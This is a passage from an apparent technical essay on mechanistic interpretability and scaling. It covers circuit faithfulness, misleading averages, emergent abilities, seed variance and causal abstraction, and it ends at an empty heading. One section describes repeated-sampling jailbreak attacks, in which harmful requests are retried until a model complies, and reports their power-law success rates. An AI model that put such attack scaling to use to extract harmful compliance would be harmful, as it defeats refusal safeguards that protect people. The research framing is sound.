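A circuit can have high mean faithfulness and still make serious errors on individual prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) as reporting that the circuit for indirect object identification fails systematically on some harmless inputs. Wu and colleagues cite Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) as reporting that circuits with good average scores can score very differently from one prompt to the next.

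Wu and colleagues argue that the most extreme scores are largely harmless. On most prompts from one template, the circuit's faithfulness was close to the ideal value of 1, but on one it was off by 20, even though they had found a separate circuit for each prompt. The worst scores tended to occur where the altered prompt hardly changed the network's output. Calculating faithfulness involves dividing by that change, which turns a small error into a very large one. The same thing happens in the network with four components, where the circuit has a faithfulness of 1.1 / 2.1 = 0.52 on the first kind of prompt and 1.1 / 0.1 = 11 on the second, but the absolute error is 1 on both.

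Researchers should therefore report the absolute error for each prompt as well as the ratio. But a small absolute error still matters if the regularity concerns which answer gets the higher logit. If the network gives the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one, with a logit difference of −0.1, a circuit that gives +0.1 is off by only 0.2 but doesn't reproduce the mistake.

Transfer scores are also averages over prompts, so Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether pairs of circuits succeeded and failed on the same prompts. In models above 70 million parameters, the two circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts. Pairs from different frequency bands agreed slightly more often than pairs from the same band, so averaging had not obscured a difference between bands. But circuits that explain a model's average accuracy equally well can still make different predictions about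 a particular prompt, as these did for 7 to 22 per cent of prompts.

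## Regularities that hold of averages across problems, skills and training runs

A pattern can hold for an average but for none of the individual cases, and averaged learning curves are the classic example. Psychologists would plot a group's average score at each stage of practice, get a smooth curve and conclude that people learn gradually. In 1956 the psychologist William Estes pointed out that infinitely many sets of individual curves could produce the same average curve, so the average is poor evidence about any one learner.

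Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners who each score about 50 per cent until they discover a rule and close to 100 per cent afterwards. Because they discover it at different times, their average rises smoothly over 100 blocks of trials, although no learner improves gradually. To avoid this smoothing, researchers can line up the records at the point where each learner reaches a set standard before averaging them. When Smith and Ell did this for people who had learned to sort striped patterns into two categories, accuracy jumped by about 40 percentage points from one block of six trials to the next. Lining up the records can itself create a jump, because every block just before the standard must fall short of it. Using simulated learners of known ability, Smith and Ell found that this effect accounted for almost none of the jump in the human data.

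Averaging can also turn one mathematical form into another. A quantity that falls exponentially loses the same proportion in every unit of time, whereas one that follows a power law loses the same proportion every time the elapsed time doubles. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* cites an analysis of 475 people in 24 experiments on learning skills. An exponential curve fitted better than a power law for more than 80 per cent of individuals, but averaging biased the results towards a power law. An explanation that assumed a power-law process in each learner would therefore have been wrong for most of these people.

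However, it matters what is being averaged. Sikström proposed that one person may hold several memory traces that fade exponentially at different rates. The person's forgetting could then follow a power law even though no single trace does.

### Sudden success from gradual improvement

In AI, the best-known dispute of this kind concerns emergent abilities, meaning tasks at which smaller language models fail and larger ones suddenly succeed. ("Emergent" here refers to suddenness, not to dependence on organisation as in Wimsatt's definition.) In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, its success rate is q¹⁰:

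| Accuracy per token | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on whole answers | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The success rate rises more than fivefold between 0.80 and 0.95, but a component did not necessarily switch on in between. Gradual changes combine into a steep curve here, whereas in Estes's case sudden changes combined into a smooth one.

The calculation depends on errors on different tokens being independent. If a model gets every token right on 80 per cent of prompts and every token wrong on the rest, its accuracy per token is still 0.80, but its success rate is 0.80 rather than the 0.11 expected with independent errors. Accuracy per token is an average over prompts, so a smooth curve does not prove that the model improves smoothly on any single prompt.

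Scoring does not explain every jump either. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) note in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that 8 per cent of the tasks with sharp jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, remained emergent by the 2023 paper's count.

### Power laws from repeated attempts

In 2024 two groups of researchers let language models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. One group used mathematics and coding problems, the other harmful requests that a model should refuse, where "success" meant getting it to comply. In both cases, the average failure rate fell roughly as a power law in the number of attempts. (Strictly, the law concerned the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost the same once failures are rare.)

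Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this power law is odd. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. They confirmed this for each of 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, so the power law must come from how p varies between problems.

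The simplest case is a set of problems for which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common. The average failure rate is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1)

| Attempts | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | Average over all p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.091 |
| 100 | less than 10⁻³⁰ | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.0099 |

Ten times as many attempts cut the average failure rate to about a tenth, while the failure rate on each individual problem falls exponentially. The average falls more slowly because the model soon solves the easy problems and the hard ones remain. In this example, a problem still unsolved after k attempts has a 1 / (k + 2) chance of being solved on the next one. After 98 failures the chance is 1 in 100, even though no problem has become harder. The average therefore violates the condition of fixed composition, but it does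 so in a regular way.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law k^−b for large k if and only if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). The uniform case has b = 1. With b = 0.5, very hard problems are more common, and cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts.

This makes the law sensitive to a small number of problems. If we remove the hardest 1 per cent of problems, those with p below 0.01, from the uniform set, the average failure rate becomes 0.99^k / (k + 1). After 1,000 attempts it is about 1 in 23 million instead of 1 in 1,001. Similarly, Llama 3 8B complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no tail of very hard requests, and the attack failure rate fell faster than any power law.

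The exponent thus describes a model together with a set of problems. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that such distributions are common because people design benchmarks to include a range of difficulty, and because researchers pay more attention to results that form neat power laws. If so, part of the explanation lies outside the model. The model's internals can still explain why p is 0.3 for one problem and 0.0001 for another.

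An estimate of the distribution of p can also be used to calculate the exponent. In tests on synthetic data, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the average.

### Discrete skills and a smooth loss curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the scaling law for prediction error, or loss, is also an average over sudden changes. Their model rests on three hypotheses:

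1. What networks learn divides into discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not.
2. Networks learn the most useful quanta first.
3. The frequencies with which prediction requires the different quanta follow a power law.

Let pₖ be the share of tokens for which a network needs the k-th most common quantum:

pₖ = k^−(α + 1) / ζ(α + 1)

Here α is a positive number that determines how quickly the frequencies fall, and dividing by ζ(α + 1) makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each token depends on one quantum, and that learning this quantum lowers the loss on the token from b to a. After a network has learned the first n quanta, its average loss is

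L(n) = a + (b − a) × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

Replacing the sum with an integral gives approximately

L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) / (α × ζ(α + 1)) × n^−α

The loss above the floor a is therefore a power law in the number of quanta learned, n. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, and the loss above the floor follows a power law in size with exponent α. If a network needs a fixed number of examples of a quantum to learn it, the number of quanta it learns from D examples grows as D^(1/(α + 1)), so the loss follows a power law in D with a smaller exponent, α / (α + 1). The exponent for training steps is also α / (α + 1) if a quantum that is half as common takes twice as long to learn.

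Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to compute whether the sum of three specific bits in a string was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as predicted. This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law when the data have the right structure, but the researchers had built that structure in.

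The evidence from language models is weaker. Across six Pythia models, loss fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.083, which means that ten times as many parameters reduce it by about 17 per cent. A seventh, larger model did not fit the trend. Loss on a few individual tokens dropped at one particular model size, as the hypothesis predicts, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on many quanta, as some traits depend on many genes, but they also admit that learning might simply be gradual. Gradual curves can't refute the hypothesis if any such curve can count as the sum of enough small jumps.

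They also tried to measure the frequencies directly. They grouped 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well by the similarity of their loss gradients, assuming that tokens with similar gradients rely on the same part of the network. Cluster sizes fell with rank with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the scaling law implies. The two agree within the uncertainty, which is at least 0.2, but this is a very weak test because any α from about 0.04 to 0.44 would pass. At the upper end of that range, ten times as many parameters would cut the loss by 64 per cent, compared with 17 per cent under the scaling law.

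*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the model's exponents with published results and finds that the model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the time needed to learn n skills is proportional to n when training uses an adaptive optimiser, one that adjusts the size of its corrections as it goes. The exponents for parameters and steps are then equal, which seems to fit the published results better. So skills may be discrete even if the original model is wrong about how quickly networks learn them.

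A smooth loss curve alone also cannot show that models learn discrete skills. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the loss may be a sum of many functions that decline at different rates as computing power grows, with one power law dominating once the models are large enough. None of these functions has to contain a jump. Estes's warning about learning curves applies here, and only evidence about the individual items being averaged can decide between the proposals.

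### Two kinds of training run

Training starts from random parameters and usually presents the data in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Most scaling studies train one network of each size, so a jump between two sizes might be due to the size or the seed.

Suppose that every run of some design ends with an accuracy of either 5 or 95 per cent, and that larger networks succeed more often:

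| Network | Share of runs that succeed | Mean accuracy | Most common accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 32.0% | 5% |
| Medium | 45% | 45.5% | 5% |
| Large | 55% | 54.5% | 95% |
| Very large | 70% | 68.0% | 95% |

The mean rises gradually while the most common result jumps by 90 points, although only the shares of successful and failed runs have changed. Someone who trains one network of each size might see a sudden improvement at any size, or even a success followed by a failure at the next size up.

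Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers that learned to add. They trained 200 networks of each size on sums up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones. At many sizes the results formed two clusters. The most common accuracy rose abruptly at one size, while the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly changed gradually. There was also a real threshold at three layers, below which no network learned to handle longer sums well and at which some did. But most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a study with one run per size would probably have misplaced the threshold.

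Exact-match scoring could have created the clusters. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, which changes continuously as the network improves. The two clusters remained. They got a similar result with the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. In each of 80 runs, they randomly reset the model's last attention layer and output matrix, then trained it further. When multiple-choice questions made up 10 per cent of the new training data, some runs learned to answer in the required format and others scored close to zero. When the share was above 20 per cent, all 80 runs scored around or above chance. These runs shared most of their initial parameters, so they only roughly approximate training a model 80 times from scratch.

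By contrast, the networks' overall training losses formed a smooth distribution with a single peak, as one would expect if the loss averages over very many skills and each run lacks a different few. Two networks can therefore fit the same scaling law even if only one has a particular ability.

### The distribution and the mechanism in each member

With two kinds of run, the average splits exactly:

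mean score = share of successes × their mean score + share of failures × their mean score

Explaining how the mean changes with size therefore requires explaining both what mechanisms make successful networks succeed and why training produces such a mechanism in a certain share of runs.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, using copies saved throughout training. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, some of the smaller networks never succeeded. All the networks with 160 or 410 million parameters did, but at quite different times, with the larger ones succeeding earlier on average. In the run they show in detail, the probability of the right token stayed very low for a long time and then rose abruptly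 between two saved copies.

They then compared the copies from just before and just after the change, much as Smith and Ell aligned their learners. They ran the earlier copy on the prompt but gave selected heads the attention weights from the later copy. Doing this for the 16 heads with the largest individual effects recovered most of the improvement. The important heads had changed from attending almost evenly across tokens to attending to particular ones, such as the previous token or the one to copy. The experiment also worked for indirect object identification. Its main limitation is that they chose and tested the heads on the same single prompt, although they report similar findings with several prompts.

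To study why learning takes so long, Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task in which each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits. Each sudden drop in the loss came when the network learned which inputs mattered for one output, and the order in which it learned the outputs varied with the random seed. When the researchers biased the attention scores towards the right inputs, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. The delay on this task therefore comes from finding the right tokens to attend to, which may also be why ordinary networks acquire abilities at random times.

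Ablating heads in one trained network can't show why networks learn to copy in seven out of ten training runs. Explaining that rate requires changing the data, size or architecture and counting the successes again, as Zhao and colleagues did when they varied the share of multiple-choice questions. It also requires many runs, because if seven of ten succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anything from about 35 to 93 per cent.

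An average over several networks does not show whether each network is inconsistent or whether the networks have consistently learned different rules. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On test sentences that distinguished the rules, networks with three layers mostly scored around 70 per cent, because they applied neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100 per cent and some scored 0. If 70 per cent of the six-layer networks had learned the grammatical rule and the rest the word-order rule, their average would also have been 70 per cent, but researchers would have had two reliable mechanisms to find in them, rather than the single unreliable one in the three-layer networks.

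An ability that arises from cooperation among components can still have a reductive explanation, as the behaviour of Wimsatt's oscillator does. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the debate over metrics misses the point, because networks' abilities arise from cooperation among simple components and are not reducible to what the components do individually. But Baherwani and colleagues found an ability that depended on several heads working together, and they could still produce it by changing those heads' attention.

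### A mechanics of learning

If such regularities depend on distributions that training creates, we would like a theory that predicts those distributions. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is starting to form and propose calling it learning mechanics. It would derive quantitative predictions from the equations of training and describe aggregate statistics instead of individual parameters. Accurate average-case predictions would take priority over strict worst-case guarantees. Michaud is among the paper's 14 authors.

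Their best examples are simplified networks that mathematicians can solve. One is a deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. With suitable data and initial parameters, one can calculate its whole course of learning. It learns the components of the task one after another, starting with the strongest. In this case, the training equations imply the staggered jumps that the quantization model assumes.

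Networks can also reach a low loss in different ways. Simon and colleagues trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by a small constant, its neurons reorganised around the three directions that the smaller network used. With a large constant, the neurons hardly moved, although the loss still fell. If a theory predicted which of these would happen, interpretability researchers would know when to expect any learned features, which they could not infer from the loss.

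Simon and colleagues see mechanistic interpretability and learning mechanics as partners, comparing the first to biology and the second to physics. They hope learning mechanics will give interpretability firmer foundations, partly by identifying the variables that matter in large models. This division of labour is sensible for the regularities discussed here, because learning mechanics can study statistics of training, such as a scaling exponent or a success rate across seeds, while interpretability studies how a particular network copies a name.

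So far the proposal is more a research programme than a theory. Its exact results mostly concern networks much simpler than transformers, and the paper lists predicting scaling laws as an open problem. The proposal's preference for average cases is also a weakness when training runs fall into two clusters, because the average may not describe any actual network. A useful theory would have to predict what share of runs falls into each cluster. Even then, a developer who knew that nine in ten runs learn to refuse a certain kind of request would still have to examine their own network to find out whether it does.

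## Grouping internal states into higher-level variables

Researchers who examine a network usually describe what they find in words, such as "the network keeps track of the subject". A description like this groups a vast number of internal states into one variable with a few values, such as "the subject is John" and "the subject is Mary". The variable can explain the network's behaviour only if states with the same value have the same effects.

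### Total cholesterol

Medicine provides the standard example of a bad grouping. Blood carries LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which protects against it. Suppose that

risk = 2 × LDL − HDL

Raising total cholesterol by 10 increases the risk of heart disease by 20 if the extra cholesterol is all LDL, and reduces the risk by 10 if it is all HDL. The effect of raising the total by 10 therefore has no definite value. Because of this, experiments that assigned patients to diets that changed their total cholesterol reached opposite conclusions about its effect on the heart, as Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) recount in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*.

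Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give a version with probabilities:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In their example, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL, independently of each other, so about 61 per cent of people with a medium total have heart disease. This figure is right for predicting who is ill, but a treatment that sets the total to medium will lead to a rate of either 10 or 80 per cent, depending on which combination of HDL and LDL levels it produces. A randomised trial of one drug would not reveal the problem, because it would produce a single clear result that holds only for drugs that change HDL and LDL in the same way.

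The total works as a variable if it captures everything that matters to the outcome. Spirtes and Scheines also consider a case where the probability of heart disease is 0.1 for a low total, 0.3 for a medium total of either kind and 0.8 for a high total. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on a second disease that depends on HDL alone, so a grouping can suit one outcome but not another.

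The circuit for indirect object identification contains a similar case. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the logit difference is 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity, where each signal is 1 if intact and −1 if inverted. Suppose someone adds the two signals into a single variable called "the subject signal". When this variable is 0, the logit difference is 1.32 if only the identity signal is inverted, but −1.32 if only the position signal is. The network gives the right name a higher logit in the first case and a lower one in the second, although the subject signal is the same. Treating position and identity as separate variables avoids the problem.

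An activation direction that sums several features can have the same defect. Suppose a direction adds a model's agreement with the user to its warmth, and the model's tendency to endorse false claims is 2 × agreement − warmth. Steering that adds 5 to each feature always raises the total by 10 and the tendency by 5. Like the trial of one drug, this experiment measures the effect of one particular mixture, not of the direction in general. A prompt that raises the total by 10 through agreement alone increases the tendency by 20, and one that does so through warmth alone reduces it by 10.

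### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction states exactly when a grouping is good enough. Let L be a detailed system, such as a network, and H a simple causal model with a few variables. A map τ takes states of L to values of H's variables, and a map ω takes interventions on L to interventions on H. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every input x and every intervention i that ω covers,

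τ(L run on x with i) = H run on τ(x) with ω(i)

Intervening on the network and then mapping the result to the simple model must give the same answer as mapping first and then intervening on the simple model. This condition resembles lumpability for Markov chains, but it also covers interventions.

Total cholesterol fails the test because adding 10 to LDL and adding 10 to HDL both raise the total by 10, so the simple model must predict the same result for both, but the actual results differ. Reversing the direction of causation does not help. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) describes a version in which total cholesterol and heart disease are correlated but, under one reading of what counts as an intervention, neither works as a cause of the other.

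*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) divides the move from a low-level model L to a high-level model H into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values of a variable. The description "the network keeps track of the subject" involves all three. It drops most components, merges several attention heads into one variable, and merges many different vectors into the single value "John".

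*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network in which some values can be merged without affecting later computation. Two of its neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are inputs of 0 or 1. Their activations are (0, 0) if the inputs are the same, and (1, 0) or (0, 1) if they differ. A variable for whether the inputs are the same merges (1, 0) and (0, 1). The next layer responds identically to these two states because it gives both neurons the same weights and so depends only on their sum. The network therefore meets the condition of equal response from economics, which LDL and HDL violate.

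### Interchange interventions

Researchers cannot try every intervention on a large network, so they usually test an abstraction with interchange interventions. This is activation patching from a source input to a base input, applied to the part that supposedly carries a variable, except that the simple model predicts the result in advance. Interchange accuracy is

number of swaps where the network's output matches the prediction / number of swaps tried

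Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

score = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

and answers "true" if the score is positive.

| p, q | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
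| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

The simple model has a variable V₁ that copies p and a variable V₂ that copies q, and it answers "true" if both are true. An obvious alignment matches V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. To test it, we can run the base input p = 0, q = 1 but give V₁ the value it has on the source input p = 1, q = 1. In the simple model, V₁ and V₂ are then both true, so the answer should be "true". In the network, the same swap changes h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94. The score is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers "false". The alignment fails, even though the network gives the correct answer on all four inputs.

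It fails because each neuron mixes both inputs. Rotating the pair of activations by 20 degrees separates them:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = p

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = q

Now the same swap changes y₁ from 0 to 1 and leaves y₂ at 1. Rotating back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, and the score is 0.08. With this alignment, this swap and all the others match the simple model's predictions.

Interchange accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the difference. Each of the two variables allows 16 combinations of base and source, making 32 swaps in all. The failed alignment gets 30 of them right (94 per cent). But 24 of the 32 swaps should leave the answer unchanged. Accuracy therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, since even a component with no effect would score 75 per cent here.

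Real networks need far more complicated rotations, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues find them with a method called distributed alignment search. It adjusts a rotation by gradient descent until the network's outputs after swaps match the simple model's predictions as often as possible. The researchers trained a small network to look at two pairs of objects and judge whether both pairs contain matching objects or neither does. The method found an alignment with 100 per cent accuracy for an algorithm that first checks each pair for a match and then compares the results.

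Even perfect interchange accuracy can mislead about what a variable represents. In a second experiment, they trained a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in only one word, such as "dog" and "mammal". They found a perfect alignment between part of the network and the variable "the first word entails the second", but that part could itself be divided into a representation of each word. Replacing both words with those from another input also replaces the relation between them, so accuracy was perfect even though the network had stored only the words. No such division was possible in the network that compared pairs of objects.

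### Aligning any network with any algorithm

A rotation is a very restricted kind of map, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens without the restriction. If researchers may apply any invertible function to each layer before swapping, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

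1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The algorithm fits into the network, with a neuron for each of its variables in the right order and at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

In outline, the proof starts from the second assumption, which implies that a layer's activations identify the input completely. A complicated enough map can therefore recover the input, calculate the value of the algorithm's variable, put this value in one coordinate and keep the rest of the information in the others. A swap that changes the variable then creates a combination of coordinates that no ordinary input produces. The map can be defined freely on such combinations, so it can send this one back to activations that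 lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The prediction therefore succeeds because of how the map was chosen, regardless of what the network normally computes.

In the proof, the spare coordinates carry the information that makes every swap give the right result. Distributed alignment search also leaves some coordinates outside the variables, but *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes these as a place for activity that makes no difference to behaviour.

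Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps, using four Pythia models and an algorithm for indirect object identification. The algorithm uses one variable to record which of two names is repeated, then outputs the other name. Flexible non-linear maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on untrained networks with random parameters. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

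The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but researchers may still fail to find it. Even the non-linear maps stayed at around 50 per cent accuracy for an algorithm that copied the first object in the comparison task, probably because the maps were too small. But the results from random networks show that a high score with a flexible map is no evidence that a network uses the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers face a dilemma, because linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, while unrestricted maps will recover any variable researchers look for. They see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

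### Testing whether the alignment generalises

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They grant that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map of this kind exists, because the map guarantees a way to control the network, at least in principle. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that judges whether two pairs are alike. One part computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Another part checks the first pair, but no other part uses its result. The result for the second pair can be worked out from the final answer and the result for the first, so a suitable map aligns the circuit with an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. But changing the result for the first pair under this map requires replacing the function that computes the final answer. Most people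 would deny that the circuit solves the task by checking each pair, and Geiger, Harding and Icard think this is because the algorithm would poorly explain what the circuit does.

In their view, a good explanation must predict behaviour nobody has yet observed. For example, a child who compares shapes and faces by checking each pair should also be able to compare arrows, provided they can tell up from down. An algorithm fitted to a network through a huge lookup table supports no such prediction. They cite experiments by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict whether language models would get altered versions of a task right. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might be changed from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

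Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. Their perfect scores came from held-out prompts that used familiar names. When they tested a learned map on names that had not appeared in its training data, accuracy was low. Ordinary held-out data therefore does not rule out memorisation, so the test prompts must differ from the training prompts in some way that should not matter to the algorithm.

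However, generalisation is a matter of degree. A map might fail on new names because it memorised the old ones, or because the network treats rare names differently. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to check whether the network still does the task on the new prompts, and whether a new map trained on some of those prompts works on the rest.

### Many explanations of one small network

Restricting the map does not by itself leave a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to allow extensive searches. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. They explained it in two ways:

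- Starting from circuits, they cut out every possible sub-network and kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate consistent with its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 labellings each, which makes more than 45,000 explanations.
- Starting from algorithms, they took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps with perfect interchange accuracy. They found 159 such alignments, including some for each algorithm.

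As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Richer tasks may therefore reduce the number of explanations, but probably not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour.

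These counts exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network may carry out the same step twice. Circuits for rare and common words also did the same job with different connections. The result for the two algorithms is more serious, because they describe different intermediate steps and both passed the strictest test. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions a similar case in published work, where two teams' explanations of the same model on the same mathematical task both seemed valid but contradicted each other.

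### Groups of neurons in language models

Yavuz (November 2026) asked similar questions about language models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* The work began from a Goodfire demonstration in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons in smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

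The first experiment used ten questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero (zero ablation) lowered the margin between the right and wrong options by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' separate effects added up to almost exactly the group's effect, and zeroing the same group lowered the margin by 24 per cent on ten new questions. The model therefore relies on these neurons, but an interchange intervention gave no sign that they carry information about which city is right, which zero ablation alone would not have revealed. Replacing their activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because they have nearly the same activation on every question.

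The second experiment used questions with an intermediate step. To name the villain who opposes the main character of *The Lion King*, for instance, a model can first identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question whose answer was the intermediate name, and checked whether the model then preferred that name:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
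| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers changed by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Answers changed by either of two subsets with no neuron in common | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Smallest subset that changed the *Lion King* answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |

Random groups never changed an answer. For many questions, separate parts of the group of 12 neurons are each enough, so it would be wrong to call these 12 *the* neurons responsible.

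Separate subsets of a group can each change the answer without being separate mechanisms. The effects of subsets were close to a scaled sum of the individual effects, so a subset changes the answer if its total is large enough. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons will reverse it, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the margin is 4, nine are needed, and any two sets of nine must overlap. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Among questions where the whole group changed the answer, separate subsets could each do so in 13 of 15 with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cut-off after looking at some of the results, so it needs confirmation on new questions.

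The groups kept their effect when Yavuz reworded a question, but had much less effect on other questions. Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the typical margin by 85 to 92 per cent. Much of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the right answer, so it is too early to say that the neurons store the variable "intermediate name".

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

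If many networks share a regularity, we may want to know whether they also share an algorithm, even one that nobody can yet describe. Sun and Toneva (March 2026) proposed a test for this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then measure similarity by how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. If two networks use the same algorithm, each should be about as similar to the other as to its own variants.

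Let s₁ be the share of trials in which the first network is closer to its own variant than to the second network, and s₂ the corresponding share for the second. Their score, congruity, is

1 − |s₁ + s₂ − 1|

If the networks are indistinguishable from each other's variants, both shares are about one half and congruity is 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, both shares are 1 and congruity is 0.

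Sun and Toneva first tried this on 600 small transformers that detect whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built each network to use one of six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. For indirect object identification, it averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier reports that the families use different circuits.

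The first experiment is more convincing because the algorithms were known. Models in the same family also share an architecture and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. The method needs a circuit to start from, since someone has to decide which components can be altered safely. It doesn't require describing the algorithm, but any mistakes in locating the algorithm carry over into its results.

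### Which restrictions to accept

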